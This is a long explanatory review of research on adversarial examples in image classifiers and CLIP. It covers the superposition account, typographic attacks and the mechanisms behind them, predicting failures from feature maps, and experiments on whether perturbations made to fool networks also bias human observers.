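Networks can tolerate interference between features because most features are absent from most pictures, so few disturb one another at once. But an attacker can activate combinations of features that rarely occur in photographs. The conditions for superposition are common. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

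### Tests of the superposition account

The idea that superposition might explain adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension. The paper was tentative about how far this applied to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition might be the primary cause.

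Their artificial networks had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The researchers controlled superposition indirectly, by changing how often each feature appeared, because a network can store more features when they are rare. They trained 30 networks on data in which a feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the type of attack used in the 2022 work.

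Changing how often features appear also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, but they also ran the reverse experiment. They used adversarial training on new networks with the same kinds of data and found fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

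In one exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped when features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Some robust networks were also harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest. As in the truck example, vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are per dimension.

Researchers can't set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each set of activations from a few of them. They applied them to versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of adversarial training. With the same number of dictionary entries, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A many-step attack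 also increased the average number of active entries in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it.

The account of Ilyas and colleagues offers another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store. Superposition would then fall because of the training, even if it had not caused the original weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that untested confounds limit what such indirect measures reveal about feature counts and interference.

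Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the right answer after every attack, so they knew that a successful attack had caused a mistake rather than changed the input's true class. The network received several pieces of evidence for each class, passed them through a narrow layer and had to name the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers predicted the best perturbation from the stored directions and compared it with the one a standard attack found. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

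The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little with each other. If the data contain strong patterns of co-occurrence, networks that start from different random weights end up with nearly the same arrangement. An attack on one network fooled another 5% of the time when the classes occurred independently, 33% when they occurred in linked pairs, and 98% when every class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring.

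Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers and used the stored class directions to predict which other classes an attack would affect. For instance, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under weak weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay made the network use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

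The correlation is thus weakest in the networks with the most room for their features, which are closest to ordinary practice. Yet ordinary networks are very easy to fool. Perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 cut the accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 95% to zero. Either most of the damaging interference happens in earlier layers, where the features are harder to identify, or something other than interference makes these networks vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

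The two accounts also overlap. Gorton and Lewis think that a perturbation towards "deer" works by activating a mix of features that interfere with "deer", many of which are themselves useful. A new classifier could then learn from those useful features, which would explain the relabelling experiment. The accounts differ over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data and the size of the perturbation allowed, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it.

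### An apple labelled "iPod"

Some failures involve features that anyone can recognise. In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. It can sort pictures into any classes a user describes in words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP's individual units, or neurons, and found many that responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

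If a word can activate the same neuron as the thing it names, a written label might change the model's answer. The researchers tested this typographic attack, which needs only pen and paper, by sticking handwritten notes on household objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that the model identified an apple as an iPod when the note on it read "iPod".

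To measure how often they work, the researchers printed a short text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The texts covered about 7% to 8% of the pixels. One photograph of a chihuahua went from 17.5% "Chihuahua", the top answer, to 83.7% "pizza". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these success rates for a classifier built on CLIP, which had been right on 74.2% of the unaltered photographs:

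| Text added | Wrong answer sought | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The last two texts don't name the class, so the model wasn't just matching a written word to an identical label. The researchers got the idea of using dollar signs by examining the model's neurons. One that OpenAI calls the finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", which suggested that adding the signs alone might make the model label a dog as a piggy bank.

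Goh and colleagues compare these mistakes to the Stroop effect. People name the colour of ink more slowly, and make more errors, when the ink spells the name of another colour, such as "green" in red letters. When the researchers had CLIP classify the ink colour in pictures of this kind, its error rate was very high. They point out that CLIP, unlike people, can't take longer over a harder item. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) later ran an exhaustive version of the test and confirmed that written words strongly affect CLIP's colour labels. It also found many neurons selective for text, especially in the deepest layers, and fewer that represented a colour across both words and images.

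In both cases, the meaning of a word interferes with a judgement about something else in the picture. But people mostly still name the right colour, and someone with time to look doesn't mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. So if people and a model weigh the same feature differently, the model can make mistakes that people don't.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) later located the part of CLIP that carries information about written words. It studied versions of the model that divide a picture into patches. Components called attention heads collect information from the patches into a summary, which the model's answer depends on. The researchers wrote wrong class names on photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the word from the summary at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word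 appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

A few heads in that half attended unusually strongly to the area with the text. Hufe and colleagues cut off the contributions of these heads, which made up at most 10.1% of all heads in any model, to the summary. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose by up to 22 points when the pictures carried misleading words and fell by less than 1 point when they didn't. Across all the collections of photographs tested, the largest gain was 31 points and the largest loss was 1.74 points. In Firestone's terms, the typographic mistake looks partly like a failure of performance, because the model had information about the object and gave the right answer more often once these heads were cut off.

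The search for these heads requires images with known text in known places. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does not need these labels, and argues that Hufe and colleagues' method becomes less reliable in deeper models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) aims to find the relevant components without training another network.

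### Predicting mistakes from a map of features

The dollar signs show that looking inside a model can reveal a mistake before anyone has seen the model make it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) used maps of features to find such mistakes. The researchers put a million ImageNet photographs through the classifier InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A program arranged the records on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers then divided the plane into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average. They also calculated which class each cell supported.

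A map of the cells that separate "grey whale" from "great white shark" contained a detector that responded to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also to the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers therefore pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the photograph as "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label changed to "baseball". Similarly, a detector for steam locomotives apparently helped the network recognise divers' air tanks, and adding a picture that resembled a locomotive could change the label from "snorkeller" to "scuba diver".

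Carter and colleagues tested ten pasted pictures for each of their examples, on 1,000 photographs at a time. The pictures produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five, or half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures weren't just covering up the original object. The examples were hand-picked from one network, and many pairs of classes produced no such attack. The success rates therefore show that some predictions from the map come true, but they don't measure how often predictions from the map would come true in general.

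The examples also differ in kind. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan can make the model label it a wok, probably because the training photographs showed more woks than frying pans with noodles in them. A person could rely on the same association. The baseball example is harder to categorize. It makes sense once someone points out that the stitching resembles teeth, but a network short of space might also learn a single detector for two unrelated objects. Goh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some of CLIP's neurons, such as one that responds to both Christmas and the word "ass".

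Researchers can also use an algorithm to find misleading features. In *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), Casper and colleagues change the internal features of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the attack contains something recognisable. One patch looked like an owl, and a ResNet-50 classified it as a great grey owl with 81% probability. When the researchers printed the patch and placed it in a scene with a pair of jeans, the network's classification changed from "jean" (98%) to "loggerhead", a sea turtle (93%).

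People can see the owl, but few would predict the turtle, so people can recognise what is in an attack without understanding why it works. Casper and colleagues therefore use the generated patches as clues for copy-and-paste attacks, in which they paste one natural photograph into another. The pasted photograph was not optimised to fool the network, so it can't contain a hidden pattern of pixels tailored to do so. If it causes the expected mistake, that supports the researcher's guess about which feature is responsible.

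More recent work tries to predict failures on ordinary inputs. *FailSAE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It reports accurately predicting when a model will fail, and compares the dictionary entries active during correct and incorrect answers to identify the concepts involved. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies the same tool to models that control robots. It collects activations from 500 task attempts, rebuilds each set from at most 64 of 2,048 dictionary entries, and looks for entries associated with success or failure.

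A feature that predicts a failure needn't cause it. For example, a feature for dim lighting might be active whenever a model fails, because dark pictures are hard for any observer. Pasting a baseball into a picture or switching off an attention head is a stronger test, since it changes the suspected cause and little else.

### Should people be swayed too?

Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial examples reliably bias people towards the attack's target, so at least some of the patterns that networks use also influence people. This counts against the strict version of the account, in which adversarial examples only alter predictive patterns that people don't use and so shouldn't affect people at all. The looser version is still consistent with this finding, because whether a feature is robust depends on the budget, which is how much the attacker can change the image. A larger budget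 lets an attacker alter more of the features that people rely on, so people's answers should shift more as the budget grows.

The superposition account makes a less definite prediction, because it depends on how the human visual system stores features. If the brain's arrangement is unrelated to the network's, the mix of bird, cat and truck evidence won't push people toward any particular class. But Stevinson and colleagues found that patterns in the data shape the arrangement, and that networks tend to store similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. People learn from many of the same patterns, so some attacks might also work on them, most plausibly between classes that look alike. A shared mistake would then suggest that people and networks arrange features similarly, not just that they use the same features. Neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis tested people.

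If an adversarial example makes a model misuse features that are familiar to people, people should notice what has changed and be able to explain why it misled the model. They may still answer correctly, as with the labelled apple, but they should respond more slowly or make more errors under time pressure, and these errors should favour the class that the added feature suggests. An experiment that gives people unlimited time and records only their final answers could miss this influence.

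## Do perturbations made to fool machines also bias people?

Perturbations made to fool machines do bias people, but only slightly. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people perturbed photographs for a fraction of a second and found that the perturbations pushed their answers towards the class that the networks gave. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the perturbations much fainter, and people's answers were still biased in the same direction. The studies aren't independent, because all seven researchers on the first also worked on the second, which reports the 2018 data again as its Experiment 1.

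### A picture shown for 63 milliseconds

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Elsayed and colleagues therefore built their simulated retina as a layer that blurred a picture increasingly towards its edges, and added it to the front of each of the ten networks. They calculated the blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen.

The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from the screen. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten flashes of a random high-contrast pattern followed, to cut short the brain's processing of the picture. Participants then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons.

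People rarely mistake a cat for a dog when they have time to look, so a weak influence would not show in their answers. When they see an image for only 63 milliseconds, they make mistakes even on clean photographs, and a weak influence can change some of their answers when they are unsure. A short exposure also limits feedback from later to earlier stages of visual processing, which is a kind of feedback these networks lack.

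Some of the photographs were clean, and others carried a perturbation towards the other class in the pair, with a budget of 32 on the 0–255 scale. That budget is eight times the usual one for ImageNet. The perturbation is visible on a screen, but someone with time to look would generally still name the original class.

### Turning the perturbation upside down

A perturbation of this size makes any picture worse, so extra mistakes alone would prove little. The researchers included a third kind of picture, in which they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation changes the pixels by the same amounts and has the same mix of fine and coarse detail, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. A dark smudge meant for a cat's ear might land near its paws. Flipping removed almost all of the attack's effect on two test networks, which changed their answers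 on at most 1.5% of the pictures with the flipped perturbation. If people make more mistakes when the perturbation is the right way up than when it is flipped, a general loss of picture quality can't be the reason.

Most participants did make more mistakes that way:

| Choice | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 people | 22 of 35 people |
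| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 people | 16 of 24 people |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 people | 23 of 32 people |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped pictures was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran and colleagues report that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points overall. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread between participants, was 0.66, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

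However, the control doesn't rule out another explanation. The upright perturbation might cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one covers less important parts. People would then make more mistakes with the upright one because the picture had lost evidence for "cat" rather than gained evidence for "dog". Two buttons can't separate these explanations, since every mistake about a cat is recorded as "dog", even if the participant thought it looked like a fox.

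### Taking away the correct answer

Elsayed and colleagues addressed much of this problem with another condition. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, they would show an aeroplane perturbed towards one of the two animals, with a slightly larger budget of 40, so both available answers were wrong. Hiding part of an aeroplane gives people no obvious reason to choose "dog" over "cat". Half the pictures were aimed at each class, so a habit of pressing "dog" would leave the rate of choosing the targeted class at 50%.

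People chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for the vegetables. This ordering also helps to answer an anonymous reviewer of the study by Elsayed and colleagues, who suspected that the effect arose because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. Spiders and snakes look much less alike, and an aeroplane looks like neither a cat nor a dog.

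Response times fit the same account. When neither answer was correct, people were quickest in the groups with the strongest bias, and the bias was statistically significant among their fast answers but not their slowest third. When the correct answer was available, they tended to be slower on perturbed pictures than on clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were significant. The researchers suggest that people hesitate over a perturbed cat because it contains evidence for both "cat" and "dog", whereas a perturbed aeroplane contains a hint of "dog" and little competing evidence.

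The reviewer also objected that people normally see the world without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the choice between cats and dogs with 50 people who could look for as long as they liked. Their error rate was still higher on the attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the control pictures (8.9%), so the effect didn't depend entirely on haste. But the researchers warned that some of the original effect might come from the perturbations covering up useful parts of the picture, since a budget of 32 is large enough to do that.

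### Two copies of the same picture

Their main experiments avoid the problem by showing participants two copies of one photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asking which looks more like a cat. Both might show the same omelette, for example, so any preference must come from the perturbations. The copies stay on the screen until the participant answers, and the perturbation budgets are only 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels.

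The researchers made the perturbations with six networks and recruited about 100 people online for each target class. Since they couldn't control how people sat or what screens they used, they required each perturbation to keep working when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted. They also kept the simulated retina, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, but found no reliably strong increase in people's bias from adding it.

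The table shows how the three experiments differ. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average over all four budgets, where 50% is chance.

| Experiment | The two copies | What the design rules out | What could still mislead | Choices the networks predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more catlike to the networks; the same cat made less catlike | Confusion about the question | One copy may just be sharper | 53% to 55% |
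| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat"; the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored | A difference in the strength or detail of the perturbations | The unmirrored copy may look more distorted | 55% to 57% |
| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat"; the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | A fixed preference for one copy | The question seems nonsensical | 55% to 57% |

In Experiment 3, the researchers mirrored the perturbation from left to right instead of turning it upside down. This is a stricter control because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The unmirrored copies looked more distorted to people, but a further test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.

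Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. People had to pick the more catlike omelette in some blocks of trials and the more trucklike one in others. Someone who always preferred the sharper copy, or the more damaged one, would pick the same omelette both times and score 50% overall. But people's choices changed with the question. The oddness of the question doesn't plausibly explain the result either, because people confused by it would guess, which would pull the result towards 50%.

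All twelve combinations of experiment and target produced a reliable bias, which grew with the perturbation budget. In Experiment 4, the researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused the bias. The perturbations also hadn't turned the pictures into something else, since people made few mistakes when classifying a single perturbed image, even at a budget of 16.

### Reliable but small

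The bias was still detectable at a budget of 2, half the usual ImageNet limit. In Experiment 4, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at that budget. A network not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3%.

A 2-point effect can be reliable because the experiment averages so many answers. Each participant completed 96 trials, excluding attention checks, or about 24 at each budget. If someone guesses 24 times, their result will typically differ from 50% by about 10 points, so a 2-point bias can't be detected in one person. But 389 people gave about 9,300 answers at the lowest budget, which reduces the typical error of the average to half a point.

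Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion. If slight influence means following the perturbation 52% of the time, a single answer that follows it has a ratio of 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, which is almost no evidence. Multiplied over 9,300 independent answers, the ratios favour slight influence over none by more than 1,000 to 1. With that many answers, it is very likely that people and networks overlap, but the overlap is still small.

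Cohen's d was about 0.2 in all three experiments at this budget. Much of the spread between participants was due to chance, because each made only 24 choices and those were close to guesses. Longer sessions would therefore have raised d without making anyone more susceptible to the perturbation. If an observer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses on the rest, people's score of 52% means following it on 4% of trials, and the network's 85.3% means following it on about 71%. The perturbation might instead bias every choice slightly, which would produce the same average.

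Inattention explains little of the gap. A participant as easily swayed as the network would have had to guess on about 94% of trials to score 52%. Someone guessing that often would probably have failed the attention checks, which had obvious answers. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people differ from the network because they learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, use vision for more than naming things, represent objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections in the brain. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

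*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This is common in experiments with weak signals, which can affect people's choices without their awareness, so asking people whether a perturbation affected them is a poor way to find out.

In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, treats the result as a reason to worry more about media designed to manipulate people. In a demonstration with a perturbation budget of 2, about 50% more of the audience raised their hands for the copy perturbed towards "cat". This is weak evidence because the audience saw only one pair of pictures and could see one another's hands. The controlled experiments found a much smaller effect and tested only ordinary objects and animals.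 It is still unknown whether a perturbation can make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Which networks sway people more?

If the bias comes from features that people and networks share, a network that processes images more like a person does should produce perturbations that bias people more. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image and gradually combine nearby results, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They trained both kinds on the same photographs, and both were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

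In a version of Experiment 4, people followed perturbations made with convolutional models 51.5% of the time and those made with self-attention models 52.5% of the time. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them wasn't statistically reliable. In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two copies of an image, one perturbed with each kind of model, and chose the more catlike, doglike, birdlike or bottle-like copy. Both copies were perturbed towards the same class at a budget of 16. People preferred the self-attention copy by 10 to 13 points, with a Cohen's d of 0.91.

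The researchers connect this preference to shape. The self-attention model had a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation, ran a standard edge detector on it and counted the pieces of edge. People tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had more pieces of edge, but the correlation was only 0.16.

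This is only suggestive evidence that shape is what matters. Both models followed texture more often than shape, and their rates differed by only about 5 points. Their whole designs also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of shape bias. Experiment 5 also lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both copies were altered toward the same class, so people could produce the same result by choosing the copy with more visible structure, without seeing anything catlike in it. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of pictures, but that doesn't rule out a general preference for edges.

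### Do people and networks pick up the same statistics?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. These statistics describe relations among many pixels at once, such as those that form a contour or the texture of fur. Simpler statistics describe single pixels (their average brightness, for example) or pairs (how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be). On this view, evolution and experience have tuned people to some of the same regularities that a network learns from its training photographs.

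Two findings support the idea. Perturbations from both network designs swayed people, so the effect doesn't depend on a convolutional network's rough resemblance to the visual cortex. The same perturbation also had less effect when mirrored, so its alignment with the picture must matter.

But alignment can also change simpler statistics. A perturbation that brightens the bright side of an edge and darkens the dark side raises the picture's contrast. When the same perturbation is mirrored, it misses the edge and raises the contrast less. The control therefore preserves the statistics of the perturbation, but not those of the finished picture. Experiment 4 doesn't fully rule out this explanation. If a softer omelette looks more catlike and a harsher one more trucklike, people's choices will change with the question even though the cue is simple.

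The explanation is also so broad that it covers almost anything that could help an observer recognise a cat, since ears and whiskers are relations among many pixels too. It leaves open whether the perturbations work through previously unknown patterns or just add a faint trace of familiar parts. Elsayed and colleagues saw hints of several mechanisms in their images, including disrupted edges, sharpened edges and altered textures, but ran no experiment to separate them. A stronger test would change one image statistic at a time and check whether people's and networks' responses shift together.

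A bias at a budget of 2 also does not show that people use the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. An attack shifts even a robust feature such as ear shape a little, which could be enough to sway someone choosing between two almost identical pictures.

How strongly a picture biases people is also only weakly related to how strongly it biases networks. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two for each pair of copies, using a network that wasn't involved in making the perturbations, and found correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. These figures probably understate the relationship, because each pair received only about 24 answers, too few to measure a bias of 5 points accurately.

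### Later evidence

No independent group seems to have repeated either study directly, but later work is relevant. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small perturbations from ordinary networks left people's judgements of an object's category highly stable, although those from robust models had much larger effects. This is compatible with a bias of a few points, because people can tend to pick one omelette as more catlike and still call both omelettes.

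Brain recordings haven't settled how the bias arises. Veerabadran and colleagues cite scans by Han and colleagues (2019) in which the early visual cortex represented adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. The perturbations couldn't bias people without such a difference, but it doesn't show that they push the brain's response towards the target class. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which tests models of the visual system against brain scans, still describes the effect of targeted noise on the brain's responses as unknown.

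Other researchers have asked whether people notice that an image has been altered. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six attacks that set no limit on how much each pixel can change. Three change a photograph's colours, and three rework it with an image generator. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, and 346 people rated pictures from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". People noticed all six attacks, giving the altered pictures average ratings from −0.52 to −1.69, depending on the attack, while genuine photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03.

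The researchers then counted how many of four other networks each altered picture fooled. This number was almost unrelated to how real the picture looked to people, with rank correlations from −0.16 to 0.08. The changes that fool many networks therefore don't seem to be the ones most obvious to people. But each picture received only about three ratings on average, so noise could hide a modest connection.

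Fazlija and colleagues also conclude that success against the attacked network doesn't correlate with going unnoticed by people. There is a possible trade-off in their averages, though. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92% of pictures, was also the easiest for people to spot, and the one that fooled it least often, on 8%, was the hardest. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success and going unnoticed is −0.83, but six attacks are too few to establish a trend. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among four attacks, although only eight people judged its pictures.

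Noticing a change is different from being swayed by it. Someone may see that a photograph has a strange red tint and still be sure that it shows a lizard. A participant in Experiment 4 may lean towards the "cat" omelette without seeing any difference between the images. The attacks in SCOOTER were untargeted, so there was no particular class for people to lean towards. Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether more conspicuous perturbations swayed people more, and found no credible evidence that they did.

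## Can people tell what a machine sees in an image that fools it?

People can often pick a network's label for a fooling image from a short list, but much less often when the other labels also suit the image. Psychologists disagree about how strongly this ability suggests that people and networks use the same features. The dispute began when Nguyen and colleagues wrote that evolutionary algorithms can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" that networks label with near certainty. Zhou and Firestone noticed that many of these images resembled the objects the networks named, and tested whether other people could see the resemblance.

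### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the researchers told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants then saw pictures that had produced such answers and guessed what the machine had called them. The first experiment used 48 patterned images that had fooled the network AlexNet into labelling them as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each image appeared above two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

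Zhou and Firestone noted that someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. In the second experiment, they therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell to 62% but stayed above the 50% expected from guessing, and they concluded that people notice deeper features than colour. Next, they showed all 48 labels at once. In another version, they didn't mention the machine's answers and asked "What is this?", with the same 48 labels to choose from.

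In another experiment, participants saw eight pictures resembling television static and had to find the one that a network called, for example, a robin. The remaining experiments used handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

| Task | Participants counted as above chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement expected from guessing |
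|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

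Zhou and Firestone reported average agreement only for the first experiment. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the other averages from Zhou and Firestone's public data.

Agreement with the machine was almost the same whether people guessed its answer or said what the picture was, so it doesn't depend on the unusual instructions. But *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), an independent blog reanalysis, points out that participants might have been naming what each picture looked like in both versions. The experiments therefore show that some of the pictures look a little like the objects the machine names, not that people can imagine how a machine sees.

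### How 88% and 10% describe the same answers

The two middle columns of the table differ because of how Zhou and Firestone counted people as above chance. Someone who guesses among 48 labels on 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone included everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one.

Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do on this measure. The probability of exactly $k$ matches is

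$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}.$$

This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for exactly one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. So a group that never saw the pictures would score about 45% on a measure where the real participants scored 88%.

The participants clearly did better than the blindfolded group, but the measure hardly shows by how much. If everyone had only a 5% chance of matching the network on each picture, 81% of them would still count as above chance. In the real data, the average participant matched the network on about 5 of the 48 pictures. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half or more.

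Firestone was one of the reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published the signed review with their replies. In the review, Firestone defended the original measure with an analogy. If someone says a diet is totally ineffective, but 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is wrong even if nobody loses much. Average weight loss measures how large the effect is, which is a different question. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the original measure can show above-chance agreement, and removed the phrase "statistically unsound" from their paper. But they pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be made, not that every fooling image is unrecognisable. They also objected that Zhou and Firestone had written of "surprisingly universal agreement", which suggests much more than 5 matches in 48.

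The blog's reanalysis used a stricter test, counting only participants whose own score was too high to put down to luck. In the 48-label task, 47.4% passed, down from 88%. Passing required at least four matches, which someone guessing would get less than 2% of the time. The lower figure is therefore still strong evidence that many people agreed with the network on something, though four matches is a small number.

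Agreement also varied widely between images. In the 48-label task, it was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images, but a few images, such as the chainlink fence, plainly showed the object. The network's label was people's most common answer for only a quarter of the images, and on average it ranked ninth. However, Zhou and Firestone found that it was among the five most common answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. So people could often narrow down the possibilities without arriving at the network's answer.

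Two of the other experiments provide weaker evidence than the table suggests. In the digit task, participants answered "8" far more often than anything else, whatever the network's answer was. Always answering "8" would score close to chance if the network's answers were evenly spread, so this habit may not explain the whole 16%, but there is little left to explain. In the static task, the same eight pictures stayed on the screen, and accuracy rose from trial to trial. Zhou and Firestone attributed the rise to practice, but the blog suggests that people could also rule out pictures they had already chosen. That can't help on the first trial, where the blog's fitted line starts at about 25%, twice the chance level.

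### Rival labels, other pictures

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out what the agreement depends on. In the first, the one with the orange "volcano" curve, agreement fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, close to chance, when the rival labels shared the picture's obvious feature. Zhou and Firestone found a much smaller drop when they used AlexNet's second choice as the rival label. Dujmović and colleagues explain that the network usually gave its first choice more than 99% of the probability. A second choice with less than 1% needn't be the alternative that people find most plausible.

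In the published review, Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen the rival labels by eye, so it was no surprise that other people chose them too. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged this risk and don't claim that people would be close to chance with all 1,000 labels. The objection makes 28.5% a weaker estimate of how well people would do in general. But people still differed from the network, which had the same rivals among its 1,000 classes and was more than 99% confident in its answer. People could use the visible features to identify a group of plausible classes, but not to tell which one the network had chosen.

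The second experiment tested whether people and networks share an idea of at least certain objects. If they do, people should recognise a penguin, for example, in any image that the network confidently labels as one. Nguyen and colleagues had made five images for each class. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object. They then showed the chosen images to new participants, who picked between the network's label and three random ones. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. For "tile roof", agreement was 75% with the picture from the first experiment but about 17% with a different one.

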